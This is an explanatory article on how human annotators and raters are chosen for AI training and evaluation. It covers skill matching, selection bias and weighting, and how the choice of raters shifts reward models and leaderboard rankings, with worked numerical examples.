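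This wasn't a controlled trial. The in-house annotators had more experience and earned an hourly wage, while the outside group was paid only for accepted conversations. The in-house group also reviewed the work, including its own. But the in-house annotators were presumably also more experienced during the pilot, when their conversations were no better, so the closer contact probably helped. Technical knowledge is a less likely explanation. All seven in-house annotators described the steps of the task in the right order, while some outside annotators who rated their own knowledge of the technology more highly got the order wrong.

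### Who writes and checks the benchmarks?

Benchmarks of expert knowledge offer some of the clearest evidence for matching people by field. For GPQA (2023), Rein and colleagues paid specialists in biology, physics and chemistry to write hard multiple-choice questions. Other specialists in the same field answered 65% of them correctly. People with similar training in a different field got 34%, compared with 25% for guessing, even though they had access to the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average.

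These specialists resemble Ana and Ben. If two of them from different fields shared an equal mix of questions from both fields, sending each question to the specialist in its field would raise accuracy from about 50% to 65%. The gap is partly deliberate, because the question writers earned bonuses for questions that outsiders got wrong.

Humanity's Last Exam (2025) shows that having experts write the questions isn't enough to ensure correct answers. Specialists around the world submitted questions, and the organisers kept only those that leading AI models had failed. People with advanced degrees then reviewed the remaining questions, but they didn't have to verify the full reasoning behind an answer if that would take more than five minutes. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with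 published evidence.

Keeping only the questions that AI models fail tends to raise the share with wrong answers in the key. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, the key is wrong for 50 of them, and the models correctly answer 90% of the other 950. The filter removes 855 sound questions and keeps 95. But it keeps almost all of the 50 faulty ones, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. About a third of the remaining questions are then faulty, up from 5%. A specialist's time is therefore much more useful after the filter than before it, and five minutes of review is unlikely to be enough.

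*Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a benchmark for reward models that judge answers about images, matched annotators to tasks more narrowly. Its researchers used Surge AI to recruit annotators for general questions, for mathematics and for each of 30 academic subjects, at $250 an hour. In the part that depends on subject knowledge, they kept only the examples whose answer a specialist judged fully correct. But they had trouble getting annotators to agree on other parts, and had to tell them to look for omissions and concentrate on major errors.

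Workers matched to a task still disagree when the work has no single right answer. In OpenAI's GDPval (2025), professionals compared an AI system's work with work by someone in their own occupation, without knowing which was which. Two graders agreed only 71% of the time.

### Dividing the work between people and AI

An AI judge is another worker that a requester can match to items. At Google DeepMind, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tried this on 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, each of which was either accurate or inaccurate. Their system works as follows:

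1. An AI model with a search engine checks the sentence 50 times.
2. The most common verdict becomes the AI's answer, and the share of usable checks that reached it becomes the AI's confidence.
3. If confidence is above 62%, the system accepts the answer. Otherwise, several workers check the sentence and the majority decides.

The AI was confident about 1,638 sentences and unsure about 280. The first row of the table follows from the other two.

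| Sentences | AI | Majority of workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI confident | 92% | 82% |
| AI unsure | 61% | 71% |
| All | 88% | 81% |

Matching is worthwhile here because the AI goes from 10 points ahead to 11 points behind. Dividing the sentences this way raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. The true gain may be slightly smaller, because the researchers picked the 62% threshold after seeing which values worked best on these sentences.

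Help from the AI raised accuracy further only when workers saw its search results and selected quotations without its reasoning and verdicts. In that case, the workers' majority answer was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%. When workers also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, they tended to repeat its mistakes.

In a later round with the same pool of workers, the quotations no longer made a detectable difference, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made workers less accurate. By then, individual accuracy without help had risen from 75% to 83% across all the sentences. Jain and colleagues credit practice for the improvement, though weaker workers may also have dropped out. Either way, a skill profile from the first round would have been out of date.

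These workers came from Prolific and had passed a filter for general competence, not for fact-checking. Specialists might have done better, but even if they had got all 280 uncertain sentences right, overall accuracy would have risen only from 91.3% to about 93.5%. About 125 of the roughly 168 mistakes left in the best version were ones the AI had made confidently, so no worker saw them. But the requester would have needed specialists for just 15% of the sentences, which makes a high hourly rate easier to justify.

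### Mixed curation

People can also guide AI judges by labelling examples for them. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Skywork-Reward-V2* to clean up 40 million comparisons from public datasets, and kept 26 million. Workers checked a small set by hand. The researchers trained a reward model, found the checked comparisons it got wrong, and retrieved similar ones from the unchecked pool. AI models labelled these after seeing comparable examples that workers had labelled. The researchers repeated the cycle eight times, then used software to filter the remaining millions.

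In the first cycle, the reward model's average benchmark score started at 71.0. Adding comparisons that only AI models had filtered raised it by 0.1 points, while adding comparisons that workers had filtered raised it by 2.3. Giving the AI models similar human-labelled examples raised it by another 0.9 points.

In a second experiment, Liu, Zeng and colleagues kept the same workers and changed what they had to work with:

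| What workers had | Gain in reward model's score |
| --- | --- |
| The conversation and the two answers | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and what a good answer needs | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and a detailed procedure | 3.2 |

Each condition used a different set of comparisons, which alone could shift the score by up to 0.6 points. That could account for the whole first gain, but the last gain is too large to explain this way. Better tools and instructions therefore made a big difference without any change in who did the work. This is one of the few experiments to measure how changes in human judging affect the resulting reward model, and a trial of skill matching could use the same design. A requester might find it cheaper to equip generalists well than to replace them with specialists.

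### Which workers can AI replace?

AI judges are a stronger argument against paying generalists than against paying specialists. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues that reward models already often outperform non-expert raters, so only the highest-quality human judgements can improve them further. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tested AI models and 165 Americans from an online panel on texts that human coders had labelled for published studies. The AI models agreed with the coders about as often as the coders agreed with one another, on both reliable and unreliable tasks. The online workers agreed with the coders less often than the AI models did.

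The evidence on specialists' work is older. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared six AI models' labels with specialists' labels in finance, law and biomedicine. Without reasoning models, the best average accuracy was 69%, and the best results on individual datasets ranged from 48% to 87%. Reasoning models were only slightly better. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which much stronger ones have since replaced, so these figures are weak evidence of what AI can do now. The range is more useful, because it suggests that a requester should test an AI judge on each task instead of relying on its average accuracy.

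The result of that test depends on which humans supply the answers. In the study of empathic conversations, the AI models' ratings were closer to the experts' than to the crowd's. Jha found the reverse on MultiPref, where all three AI judges agreed more with crowd workers than with specialists. One judge, an Alibaba Qwen model, matched the crowd's verdict 54% of the time and the specialists' 47%. Jha suggests that the models may have learned crowd workers' preferences from their own training data, but couldn't check this. A company that tested the same judge on the same items could report either figure as its agreement with humans.

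## How does choosing workers by skill bias a sample?

A skill test can unintentionally change the range of opinions among workers when a trait such as schooling affects both their chance of passing and the answers they would give. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, give the example of a cyclist annoyed by cars parked in bike lanes, who may be keener than most people to label photographs of possible violations and may also see violations where others don't. Survey researchers have studied this kind of selection bias for decades, because people who answer surveys also tend to differ from people who don't.

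### Where people drop out

A worker's answer reaches the requester only if the worker hears about the work, signs up, passes the test, gets an offer, accepts it and finishes the task. Small differences at each stage compound. If each stage keeps 90% of one group and 80% of another, 53% of the first group and 26% of the second will get through all six, so two groups that started out the same size would end up at a ratio of about two to one.

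Language and internet access affect who hears about the work. Five of the leading platforms for short tasks operated in English, according to the World Economic Forum's *Digital Labour Platforms Impact Working Conditions. Here's How* (2020), and BusinessWorld reports a World Bank warning that online gig work could exclude people without internet access. People without internet access can also answer survey questions differently. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) examines a COVID-19 survey by the news site Axios and the polling company Ipsos, which gave tablets and internet access to people without internet at home. In one round, leaving out 21 of these people would have raised the estimated vaccination rate by half a percentage point.

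Country and schooling affect who signs up. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that Prolific's pool for each language skewed towards different levels of education, and that Prolific had too few Chinese participants to balance the samples. Schooling also affected who replied to the US Census Bureau's vaccination survey, which Bradley and colleagues examined. Only 14% of respondents had no education beyond high school, compared with 39% of US adults. Among respondents, 39% of those with a high-school education had received a vaccine, compared with 67% of those with postgraduate degrees.

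Entry requirements can select for schooling directly. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes a project that hired workers to label quotations, including some about decisions to vaccinate. The workers had to live in the US or UK, speak English as a first language, have an approval rate of at least 95% and have attended some college. On the census figures, the college requirement alone would exclude about 39% of US adults. The project's test questions were less of a problem, because the researchers chose examples that people had strongly agreed on in an earlier round. Clear examples mostly test whether someone understands the task, while disputed ones would favour people who share the opinions of whoever wrote the answer key.

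Choosing the most prolific workers probably favors people with more free time, whose lives may also differ in other ways. For an early chatbot project, Anthropic mainly hired Master Workers on Mechanical Turk and chose the most prolific, according to *Decoding Alignment* (2025). More than 70% of the project's workers had an undergraduate or master's education, whereas about 30% of US adults have a four-year degree. Some of that gap presumably reflects who was already on the platform. In *The Daily Lives of Crowdsourced U.S. Respondents*, Rinderknecht, Doan and Sayer (2025) compared the time diaries of 292 people on Mechanical Turk and Prolific with those from a national survey. The platform workers did less housework and care work and spent more time alone, even after the researchers adjusted for demographic differences. A pool with few carers might judge a chatbot's advice about a crying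 baby differently from the public.

Matching workers to tasks can add to a sample's bias. Even if the pool of workers were a perfect cross-section of the public, a program that sent every health question to people with medical profiles would collect only their opinions about health.

Income and public spirit can affect who accepts the work. People who need the money are more likely to accept low pay, and they may judge advice about debt differently from people who don't need it. As for public spirit, the National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) reports that people who volunteer are more likely to answer surveys. Surveys with low response rates therefore tend to overestimate how many people volunteer.

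Stamina and free time affect who finishes. Most people in CrowdCog's assignment group left after a single unit of work. In *Hotter and Colder* (2025), a project to label Icelandic blog comments, fewer people reached the tasks near the end of the list. Participants made about 114 judgements on average, but the median was 27.5, so a few people with more time or patience did much of the work. The National Research Council notes that researchers studying people who leave a survey partway through have the advantage of already holding some of their answers. A platform could likewise compare the early answers of workers who left with those of workers who stayed.

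### Calculating the bias

The size of the bias depends on how strongly selection and answers go together:

bias = covariance of selection and answer / share selected

The covariance is the product of two differences, averaged over the whole population: each person's chance of selection minus the average chance, and their answer minus the average answer. Flygare and Hedlin, in *Empirical Study on the Size of Nonresponse Bias*, credit the formula to the statistician Jelke Bethlehem, who published it in 1988.

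Suppose a requester wants to know what share of the public finds a chatbot's reply acceptable. The public consists of two equal groups. 70% of the first group and 40% of the second find the reply acceptable, so the true figure is 55%. In the first group 60% of people pass an entry test, and in the second 20% do, so 40% pass overall.

1. The first group's chance of passing is 20 points above average and its approval is 15 points above average. Multiplying these gives 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03.
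2. The second group is below average by the same amounts, and (-0.2) × (-0.15) is also 0.03.
3. The covariance is the average of the two, 0.03. Dividing it by the share selected, 0.4, gives a bias of 0.075, or 7.5 percentage points.

Of every 100 people who pass the test, 75 come from the first group, where 70% find the reply acceptable, and 25 come from the second, where 40% do. So 62.5% of the pool will find the reply acceptable (0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 40%). This can happen even if the test measures skill very well.

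A strict test doesn't necessarily bias the sample. If it passed 20% of both groups, the pool would be half the size but the bias would be zero. An easier test can even increase the bias. If it passed 90% of the first group and still only 20% of the second, the pool would grow but the result would be 64.5%. Surveys show a similar pattern, as the National Research Council cites a compilation of 59 studies that found very little correlation between the share of people who didn't respond and the size of the bias.

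A requester can't calculate the covariance from the pool alone, because people who fail the test never give an answer. The requester could pay a random sample of them to judge a few items anyway. Survey researchers do something similar when they follow up with people who didn't respond.

### More workers from the same pool

With 1,000 answers from this pool, the estimate is 62.5%, give or take 3 points. With 100,000 answers, it is still 62.5%, but the margin of error shrinks to 0.3 points, so the requester becomes more confident in the wrong figure. The estimate stays off by 7.5 points however many answers the requester buys. A random sample of about 44 people from the public would typically be off by the same amount.

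Bradley and colleagues found a much more extreme case. A survey that recruited people through Facebook collected about 250,000 answers a week, yet by May 2021 it overestimated vaccination by 17 percentage points. In April, its estimate was no more accurate than one from a random sample of fewer than ten people. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) reports that in India, about 25,000 answers a week to the global version of the survey gave an estimate only as accurate as one from a random sample of two people.

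*Big data, big problems* (2021), by the designers of one of the American surveys, objects that no single number can show whether a survey suits every purpose. It calculates that their survey was as useful for deciding where to send resources as a random sample of thousands or tens of thousands of people a week. A biased pool of workers may likewise be good enough for some purposes. If it overstates the approval of two chatbots by the same amount, it will still rank them correctly.

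### Weighting by group

A requester who knows each worker's group can give some answers more weight. The usual weight is the group's share of the public divided by its share of the pool. Here the weight is 50/75, or 0.67, for the first group and 50/25, or 2, for the second. The first group then contributes 0.75 × 0.67 × 70%, or 35 points, and the second contributes 0.25 × 2 × 40%, or 20 points, which add up to the true figure of 55%.

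Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because half of it now depends on a quarter of the workers. When the weights average 1, as they do here, the standard formula is

effective number of answers = actual number / (1 + variance of the weights)

The variance is 1/3, so 1,000 answers carry about as much information as 750 equally weighted ones.

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, applied this idea to training data by copying answers from the group with too few workers. In their simulation, each tweet had six answers from people who were slow to call tweets offensive and three from people who were quick to do so, although the two types were equally common in the population. Copying the three answers once gave six from each group, but the resulting 12 answers carry only as much information as eight.

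Models trained on the copied data predicted the share of people who would call a tweet offensive about as well as models trained on a balanced sample. The results for hate speech were less clear, probably because the data contained so little of it. The simulation also made weighting look easier than it is, because workers differed only in which of the two types they belonged to.

AI developers rarely weight workers' answers, according to *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026). One reason is that developers often collect only about three answers per item, and three people can't represent the public. But a developer with thousands of items can still balance the groups of workers across all the items.

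### When the people who pass aren't typical

Weighting assumes that, within each group, people who pass answer like people who fail. Suppose instead that 55% of those who pass in the second group find the reply acceptable. They make up 20% of the group, and the group's overall figure is still 40%, so the figure for those who fail must be 36.25%. Weighting now gives 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 55%, which is 62.5%. This corrects the second group's share of the sample, but the estimate is still biased because the members who passed don't answer like the group as a whole.

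This might happen if the second group had less schooling on average, and its few members with the most schooling passed the test and shared more of the first group's views. Weighting by both group and schooling might then help, but only if the requester had recorded workers' schooling.

Weighting answers by demographics can fail badly to correct a biased sample. The Census Bureau weighted its vaccination survey by education and race, among other things, but by May 2021 the survey was still overestimating vaccination by 14 points. The weights were also so uneven that 75,000 answers carried only as much information as about 16,000 equally weighted ones. Volunteers pose a similar problem because they answer surveys more often than other people in the same demographic group.

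*Gradient-Boosted Pseudo-Weighting* (2025) also lists the assumption that everyone has some chance of getting into the sample. If nobody from the second group passed the test, there would be no answers from that group to weight.

The requester can't check the first assumption using only the answers of people who passed. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (2018), a tutorial on a similar problem in medicine, recommends seeing how the conclusions change if the assumption is wrong by various amounts. Here, the requester might guess that in the second group, approval is 0 to 20 points lower among people who fail than among people who pass. The estimate for the public would then be between 54.5% and 62.5%, which is a wide range but includes the true figure.

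### Quotas, other tests and other recruits

A quota sets the number of workers from each group in advance. In our example, the requester would keep testing people until 500 from each group had passed. That takes about 830 people from the first group and 2,500 from the second, a third more in total than it takes to find 1,000 passers without quotas. Every answer then counts equally. But quotas, like weighting, assume that the people who pass are typical of their group. If the second group's passers aren't, the result will still be 62.5%.

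A second entry test could admit people who fail the first. Suppose the original test requires an essay in English, and the requester adds a practical test of the same skill in the second group's own language. If half of the people in the second group who failed the first test pass the new one, 60% of each group will get in. If those new passers are typical of the people in their group who failed the first test, the workers admitted from the second group will average 42.5%, much closer to the true 40%.

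| Method | Second group's passers are typical | Second group's passers answer at 55% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No adjustment | 62.5% | 66.25% |
| Weighting or equal quotas | 55% | 62.5% |
| Second entry test | 55% | 56.25% |
| True figure | 55% | 55% |

The second test would also let the requester see that the route into the pool affects the answers, which weighting can't do. In the last column, the second group's approval is 55% among people who passed the first test and about 36% among those who got in through the second. Requiring everyone to pass both tests would instead narrow the pool further.

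The remaining option is to recruit outside the platform. Ipsos recruits its survey panel by mailing invitations to randomly chosen addresses. In May 2021, the Axios-Ipsos survey's vaccination estimate was off by about 4 percentage points with only about 1,000 responses per round, while the Facebook survey's was off by 17. Bradley and colleagues also weighted one of the March Axios-Ipsos rounds only by age and gender, to roughly imitate the Facebook survey's method. That round then overestimated vaccination by 2 points, compared with the Facebook survey's 11, so most of the Axios-Ipsos survey's advantage came from recruitment.

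Randomly recruited samples aren't always more accurate than volunteer samples, though. In a 2016 Pew Research Center comparison, which Eckman and colleagues include in their course, Pew's own randomly recruited panel missed 20 benchmarks by an average of 7.8 points, while the best volunteer sample missed them by 5.8.

Other kinds of outside recruitment may replace one bias with another. *Hotter and Colder* recruited most of its workers through Facebook groups, with advertisements about the benefits of detecting hate speech. People who respond to such an advertisement may be quicker than others to see hate speech. More than a third of the workers also had master's degrees. Mailing invitations to random addresses avoids this problem, but it would be a very expensive way to find rare specialists such as organic chemists.

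### When the bias is harmless

Selection bias does no harm if an item has a correct answer and the selected workers know it. Suppose 40% of the public would correctly say whether a drug dose is within the official guideline, and a test admits pharmacists who get it right 95% of the time. This pool would misestimate public opinion by 55 points, but the requester wants to know about the dose, and the bias is entirely towards the right answer. Weighting the answers to match the public would not help, and could make them less accurate if it gave more weight to the least knowledgeable workers.

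Pharmacists' training doesn't make their answer correct when the question is whether a reply to a frightened patient is kind enough. Even when a question has a correct answer, workers' other traits can affect their accuracy. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,784 people from a Prolific sample that matched US adults on age, sex and ethnicity. They asked them to check carbon-emission figures from company reports against values that an AI had supposedly suggested. People who were sceptical of AI caught more of the errors, and attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographics did. If enthusiasm for AI makes people more likely to sign up for this kind of work, the pool will be worse at it than the public would be, and quotas for age and sex won't fix that.

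Which workers choose to answer an item can also matter. In simulations, *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023) found that the accuracy of combined answers depended heavily on whether the workers who answered most often were also the most accurate. A requester can usually check this only by using gold items, whose correct answers are already known.

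## How much does the choice of workers change what AI systems learn and how they score?

Changing who judges an AI system's answers typically shifts the resulting model's behaviour by a few percentage points, or a model's place on a leaderboard by a few ranks. That can change which of two similar models ranks higher. But in one experiment that measured both, how researchers combined workers' ratings mattered more than which group gave them. Changing the workers also has little effect on what a model learns if all the answers they see reflect the same values.

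### What a test of agreement measures

OpenAI chose about 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI to train InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes three tests that candidates took:

- They flagged text they considered sensitive, and the researchers compared the flags with their own.
- They ranked several outputs by quality, and the researchers again compared the results with their own.
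- They wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers marked out of seven.

The researchers then used their judgement to choose people, with soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on flagging and ranking and a score of six for writing. Text counted as "sensitive" if it could arouse strong negative feelings, and this included political and judgemental text, so careful people could easily disagree about which text qualified.

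A test like this measures skill on factual items and opinion on contested ones. Suppose it has 20 items of each kind, it is graded against the researchers' answers, and they are right on every factual item.

| Candidate | Agreement on factual items | Agreement on contested items | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hana | 90% | 80% | 85% |
| Ivo | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Jo | 75% | 80% | 77.5% |

With a cutoff of 75%, Hana and Jo pass and Ivo fails. Ivo knows as much as Hana and more than Jo, but he doesn't share the researchers' opinions. A cutoff of 80% on the factual items alone would admit Hana and Ivo instead.

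The 75% cutoff was also demanding. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which describes an earlier OpenAI project on summarising text, reports that researchers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. If the InstructGPT ranking test was equally hard, a typical researcher would have scored just below the cutoff. In the earlier project, leaving out the workers who agreed least with the researchers didn't help, but taking the most common of three workers' labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

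OpenAI acknowledged in its paper that the model was learning the researchers' preferences as well as the workers', and didn't claim that either group was the right one to learn from. The researchers also wanted a team that could recognise what offends different groups. They couldn't legally hire by demographic group, so they asked candidates which topics and cultures they felt comfortable judging. Coyne sees a conflict between this aim and testing candidates for agreement with the researchers, because such a test can exclude people who would notice what the researchers had missed.

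Selecting workers for agreement was common. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of training on human feedback, lists agreement with other workers and agreement with experts as two standard screening criteria. In 2022, according to Coyne, Anthropic instead chose workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and banned only a few whose work was very poor.

Prolific now advertises different workers for different tasks, with credential-checked experts for medical and legal review, pre-qualified evaluators for comparing models, and representative samples for deciding what counts as harmful. That division is sensible. Prolific also offers people "selected for discernment" to judge taste, which it describes as having "no single correct answer", but what it means by discernment is less clear. Without a correct answer, a test of discernment may just measure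 agreement with whoever wrote the test.

### The same answers, different raters

To find out how much raters differ, researchers need to show them the same outputs. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans from several age and ethnic groups rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104.

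A safety expert at the company had also labelled each conversation, and five others had checked the label. The expert and the majority of raters disagreed on 34% of the conversations. In 30% only the expert considered the conversation unsafe, and in 4% only the majority did.

A worker who always sided with the majority would therefore have agreed with the expert 66% of the time and failed a 75% cutoff. These conversations were designed to be provocative, so agreement on ordinary ones would probably be higher. But on conversations like these, a test based on the expert's labels would favour people who are stricter than the public.

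The experts might recognise dangers that most people miss, but they also write the company's guidelines for raters, so their labels may partly reflect company policy. The comparison can't separate these explanations.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, looked more closely at differences between groups. They recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany through Prolific to rate a shared set of 1,761 chatbot replies to prompts about gender. Each person rated five replies for toxicity, helpfulness, sensitivity, stereotyping and emotional awareness.

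Men rated replies as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than white participants did. Given the type of statistical model, these percentages are probably differences in odds. If a woman had a 50% chance of rating a reply above a certain level of toxicity, a man would have about a 45% chance. If a white participant had a 50% chance of rating a reply above a certain level of emotional awareness, a Black participant would have about a 59% chance.

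The researchers tested whether workers' gender, age, politics or ethnicity affected their ratings of the five qualities, and found a significant effect in only seven of the 20 combinations. Politics, for example, made no detectable difference to ratings of toxicity, helpfulness or stereotyping. A study of this size could have missed small effects but is unlikely to have missed large ones.

People within a group also disagreed a lot. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement on toxicity ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 within the six groups the researchers examined. Knowing that a worker is a conservative or a woman therefore does fairly little to help a requester predict how that worker will rate a particular reply.

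OpenAI hired a second set of workers from the same suppliers without giving them the screening test, and they ranked the models in much the same way as the screened workers. They agreed with each other slightly more often, 77% of the time compared with 73% for the screened workers. But this is weak evidence that screening makes no difference to rankings. People preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and with a gap that wide, most groups of workers would rank the two models in the same order.

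### When people choose the topic

In larger studies, people could talk to models about whatever they liked. This is closer to ordinary use, but it makes differences between groups harder to interpret, since one group may prefer a model only because it handles that group's favourite topics well.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people born in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, with samples matched to the census in the UK and US. Each participant wrote an opening message, scored replies from up to four models, and continued with the one they scored highest.

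Where people lived affected the rankings. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall. One of Meta's Llama models fell seven places in Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven in Africa. These shifts are among the largest of many, though, and some of the variation must be noise. When Kirk and colleagues drew random groups of 100 participants, the results varied so much that the top ten models were hard to tell apart.

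Topics affected the rankings too. Zephyr, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversial subjects and poorly when people could talk about anything, while Anthropic's Claude 2 did the opposite. Older people asked more about elections and travel than younger people did. The researchers reduced the effect of topic by giving each type of conversation equal weight, and found that people from different backgrounds often raised the same subjects. In one cluster of messages asking whether God exists, seven writers were religious and seven weren't. But neither the weighting nor this overlap rules out topic as an explanation for a particular group's ranking.

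Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, describe a much larger study called HUMAINE. They recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK, who each talked to two anonymous models at once for at least three turns and then compared them. Across 28 models, the average difference between a model's rank in one group and its overall rank was:

| Groups compared | Average shift in rank |
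| --- | --- |
| Age | 2.8 places |
| Political affiliation | 1.5 places |
| Ethnicity | 1.3 places |

Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups. The researchers collected roughly equal numbers of comparisons from each group, so chance should have affected all three rows similarly and can't easily explain why age stands out. Differences in topic might explain it, since participants chose their own topics and the researchers didn't control how demanding the conversations were.

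A shift of three places can also reflect a very small difference in preference, because many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. The top of the table was steadier. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 96% chance of being the best model overall, and it came first among older people in both countries.

All three researchers work for Prolific, which sells representative samples and so benefits from evidence that they matter. But the researchers also reported that people declared a tie 65% of the time when asked which model was better on trust, ethics and safety. Petrova and colleagues suggest that ordinary conversations rarely reveal these qualities. If so, a requester would need different conversations, and a more representative sample wouldn't help.

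### From ratings to models

A reward model may be better at predicting the choices of the workers who trained it than those of other people. OpenAI tested this by splitting its InstructGPT workers into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% for workers whose choices the reward model had trained on and 69.6% for the others. The drop is small, but all five groups had passed the same screening, so the test doesn't show how well the reward model would have predicted the choices of people who hadn't.

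Ali and colleagues trained separate models on ratings from different groups, with the same number of ratings per group. They repeated the experiment with seven base models and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini score the results. They also varied how they handled disagreement while keeping the raters the same.

| Training data compared | Difference in the model's score |
| --- | --- |
| Women's ratings instead of men's | 3.5 points less toxic |
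| Liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' | 4.9 points more emotionally aware |
| White raters' instead of Black raters' | 4.6 points more emotionally aware |
| All ratings instead of a majority vote | 8.4 points less toxic |
| All ratings instead of only unanimous ones | 20.3 points less toxic |

The effect of each group was also narrow. Training on women's toxicity ratings, for example, made no detectable difference to emotional awareness.

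The last row probably exaggerates the harm of discarding disagreement. Raters disagreed on 85% of the replies, so keeping only unanimous ratings left about 15%, and a model trained on so little data would probably do worse anyway. The amount of data doesn't explain the poor result for majority voting, because averaging also left one rating per reply and worked almost as well as keeping every rating. If one of three people finds a reply very toxic, that rating still raises the average, but a majority vote may discard it. With about three ratings per reply on a five-point scale, many replies would have no majority, so the result for majority voting may depend on how the researchers handled those replies.

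"Less toxic" here also means judged less toxic by GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with human experts 85% of the time. But those experts are another group with its own standards. The experiment shows that the choice of raters changes a model, but determining which group's model is best requires first deciding whose idea of toxicity to use.

Changing the workers has little effect if the replies they compare don't differ in ways the workers would disagree about. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If both candidate replies are secular, religious and secular workers will both pick the better-written one, and the preference data will look the same.

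*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compared people's preferences with the replies of 21 AI models. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in five countries. They chose between replies that the researchers had selected to express different values, and their choices varied widely within every country. But when the models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their replies leaned towards secular values and self-expression, a combination that matched only 41% of people's preferences.

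Developers usually collect preference data by having models generate several replies to a prompt independently. When Zhang and colleagues generated sets of four replies this way, on average only 15% of the sets included a reply with traditional values. Asking the model to write four replies "that represent diverse values" raised the share to 60%. Standard training methods did poorly at teaching a model traditional values from the replies in the PRISM dataset, even though its participants were unusually varied. The same methods did much better with the more varied replies.

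This may help explain why reward models represent some people badly. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared reward models' scores with people's opinions on controversial topics. The models matched the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and sometimes rewarded harmful stereotypes. Instructing them to take a particular group's point of view wasn't enough to fix this. The workers who supplied the training data may be partly responsible, but so may the replies they saw and the text the underlying language model had already learned from.

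Developers can miss such problems if the people who trained a model also evaluate it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) calls this practice "perilous". A good result shows that the model has learned to please those workers, perhaps by catering to their odd habits, but it doesn't show that the model would please anyone else.

### Who votes on a leaderboard?

Chatbot Arena, the best-known public leaderboard based on human preferences, has no entry test for voters. Anyone can type a prompt, read replies from two anonymous models and vote for one. Voters are self-selected, so they may differ from the public in age, profession and interest in AI.

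Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes by people under 35 and 45% of votes by everyone else. If 30% of the public is under 35, A would win 49.5% of the public's votes, which is nearly a tie. On a website where 80% of voters are under 35, A would win 57% and lead by about 49 points on the Elo scale, a chess rating system that leaderboards also use. More votes from the same mix of people would make that lead look more certain without correcting the bias.

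Kirk and colleagues compared PRISM's rankings with rankings from Arena votes. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM, and open models such as Zephyr did significantly better. Different voters could explain this, but PRISM's participants were also paid, and they talked more about values and controversies, while Arena's voters asked for more help with coding and other tasks. A leaderboard's result therefore doesn't necessarily apply to other people and uses, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the people.

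Voters can also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examines why people's verdicts on Arena have stayed fairly steady while the models have improved. Regular users may have raised their standards, or more demanding people may have joined. To distinguish these explanations, the study compares the same voters' verdicts on the same pair of models more than a month apart. It also compares the first recorded votes of people who joined at different times. Neither comparison would be possible with only vote totals.

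Selective publication can distort scores regardless of who votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Arena had let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the highest score by about 100 points. A real lead of that size would mean winning 64% of votes. Even a perfectly representative panel of voters would not prevent this, because the best of ten noisy scores is usually too high.

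*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) objects more broadly that such leaderboards measure how persuasive a model is to typical users with typical questions. This is a fair criticism of using them to choose a model for long or specialised work. It is less of a problem for a company that wants to know which chatbot typical users will like, provided the voters are typical.

### Error or information?

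Researchers interpret disagreement among workers in two ways, and each is right for some tasks. Some treat it as error, which better workers and clearer instructions should reduce. Others treat it as information about real differences between people, which selecting workers and majority voting can remove.

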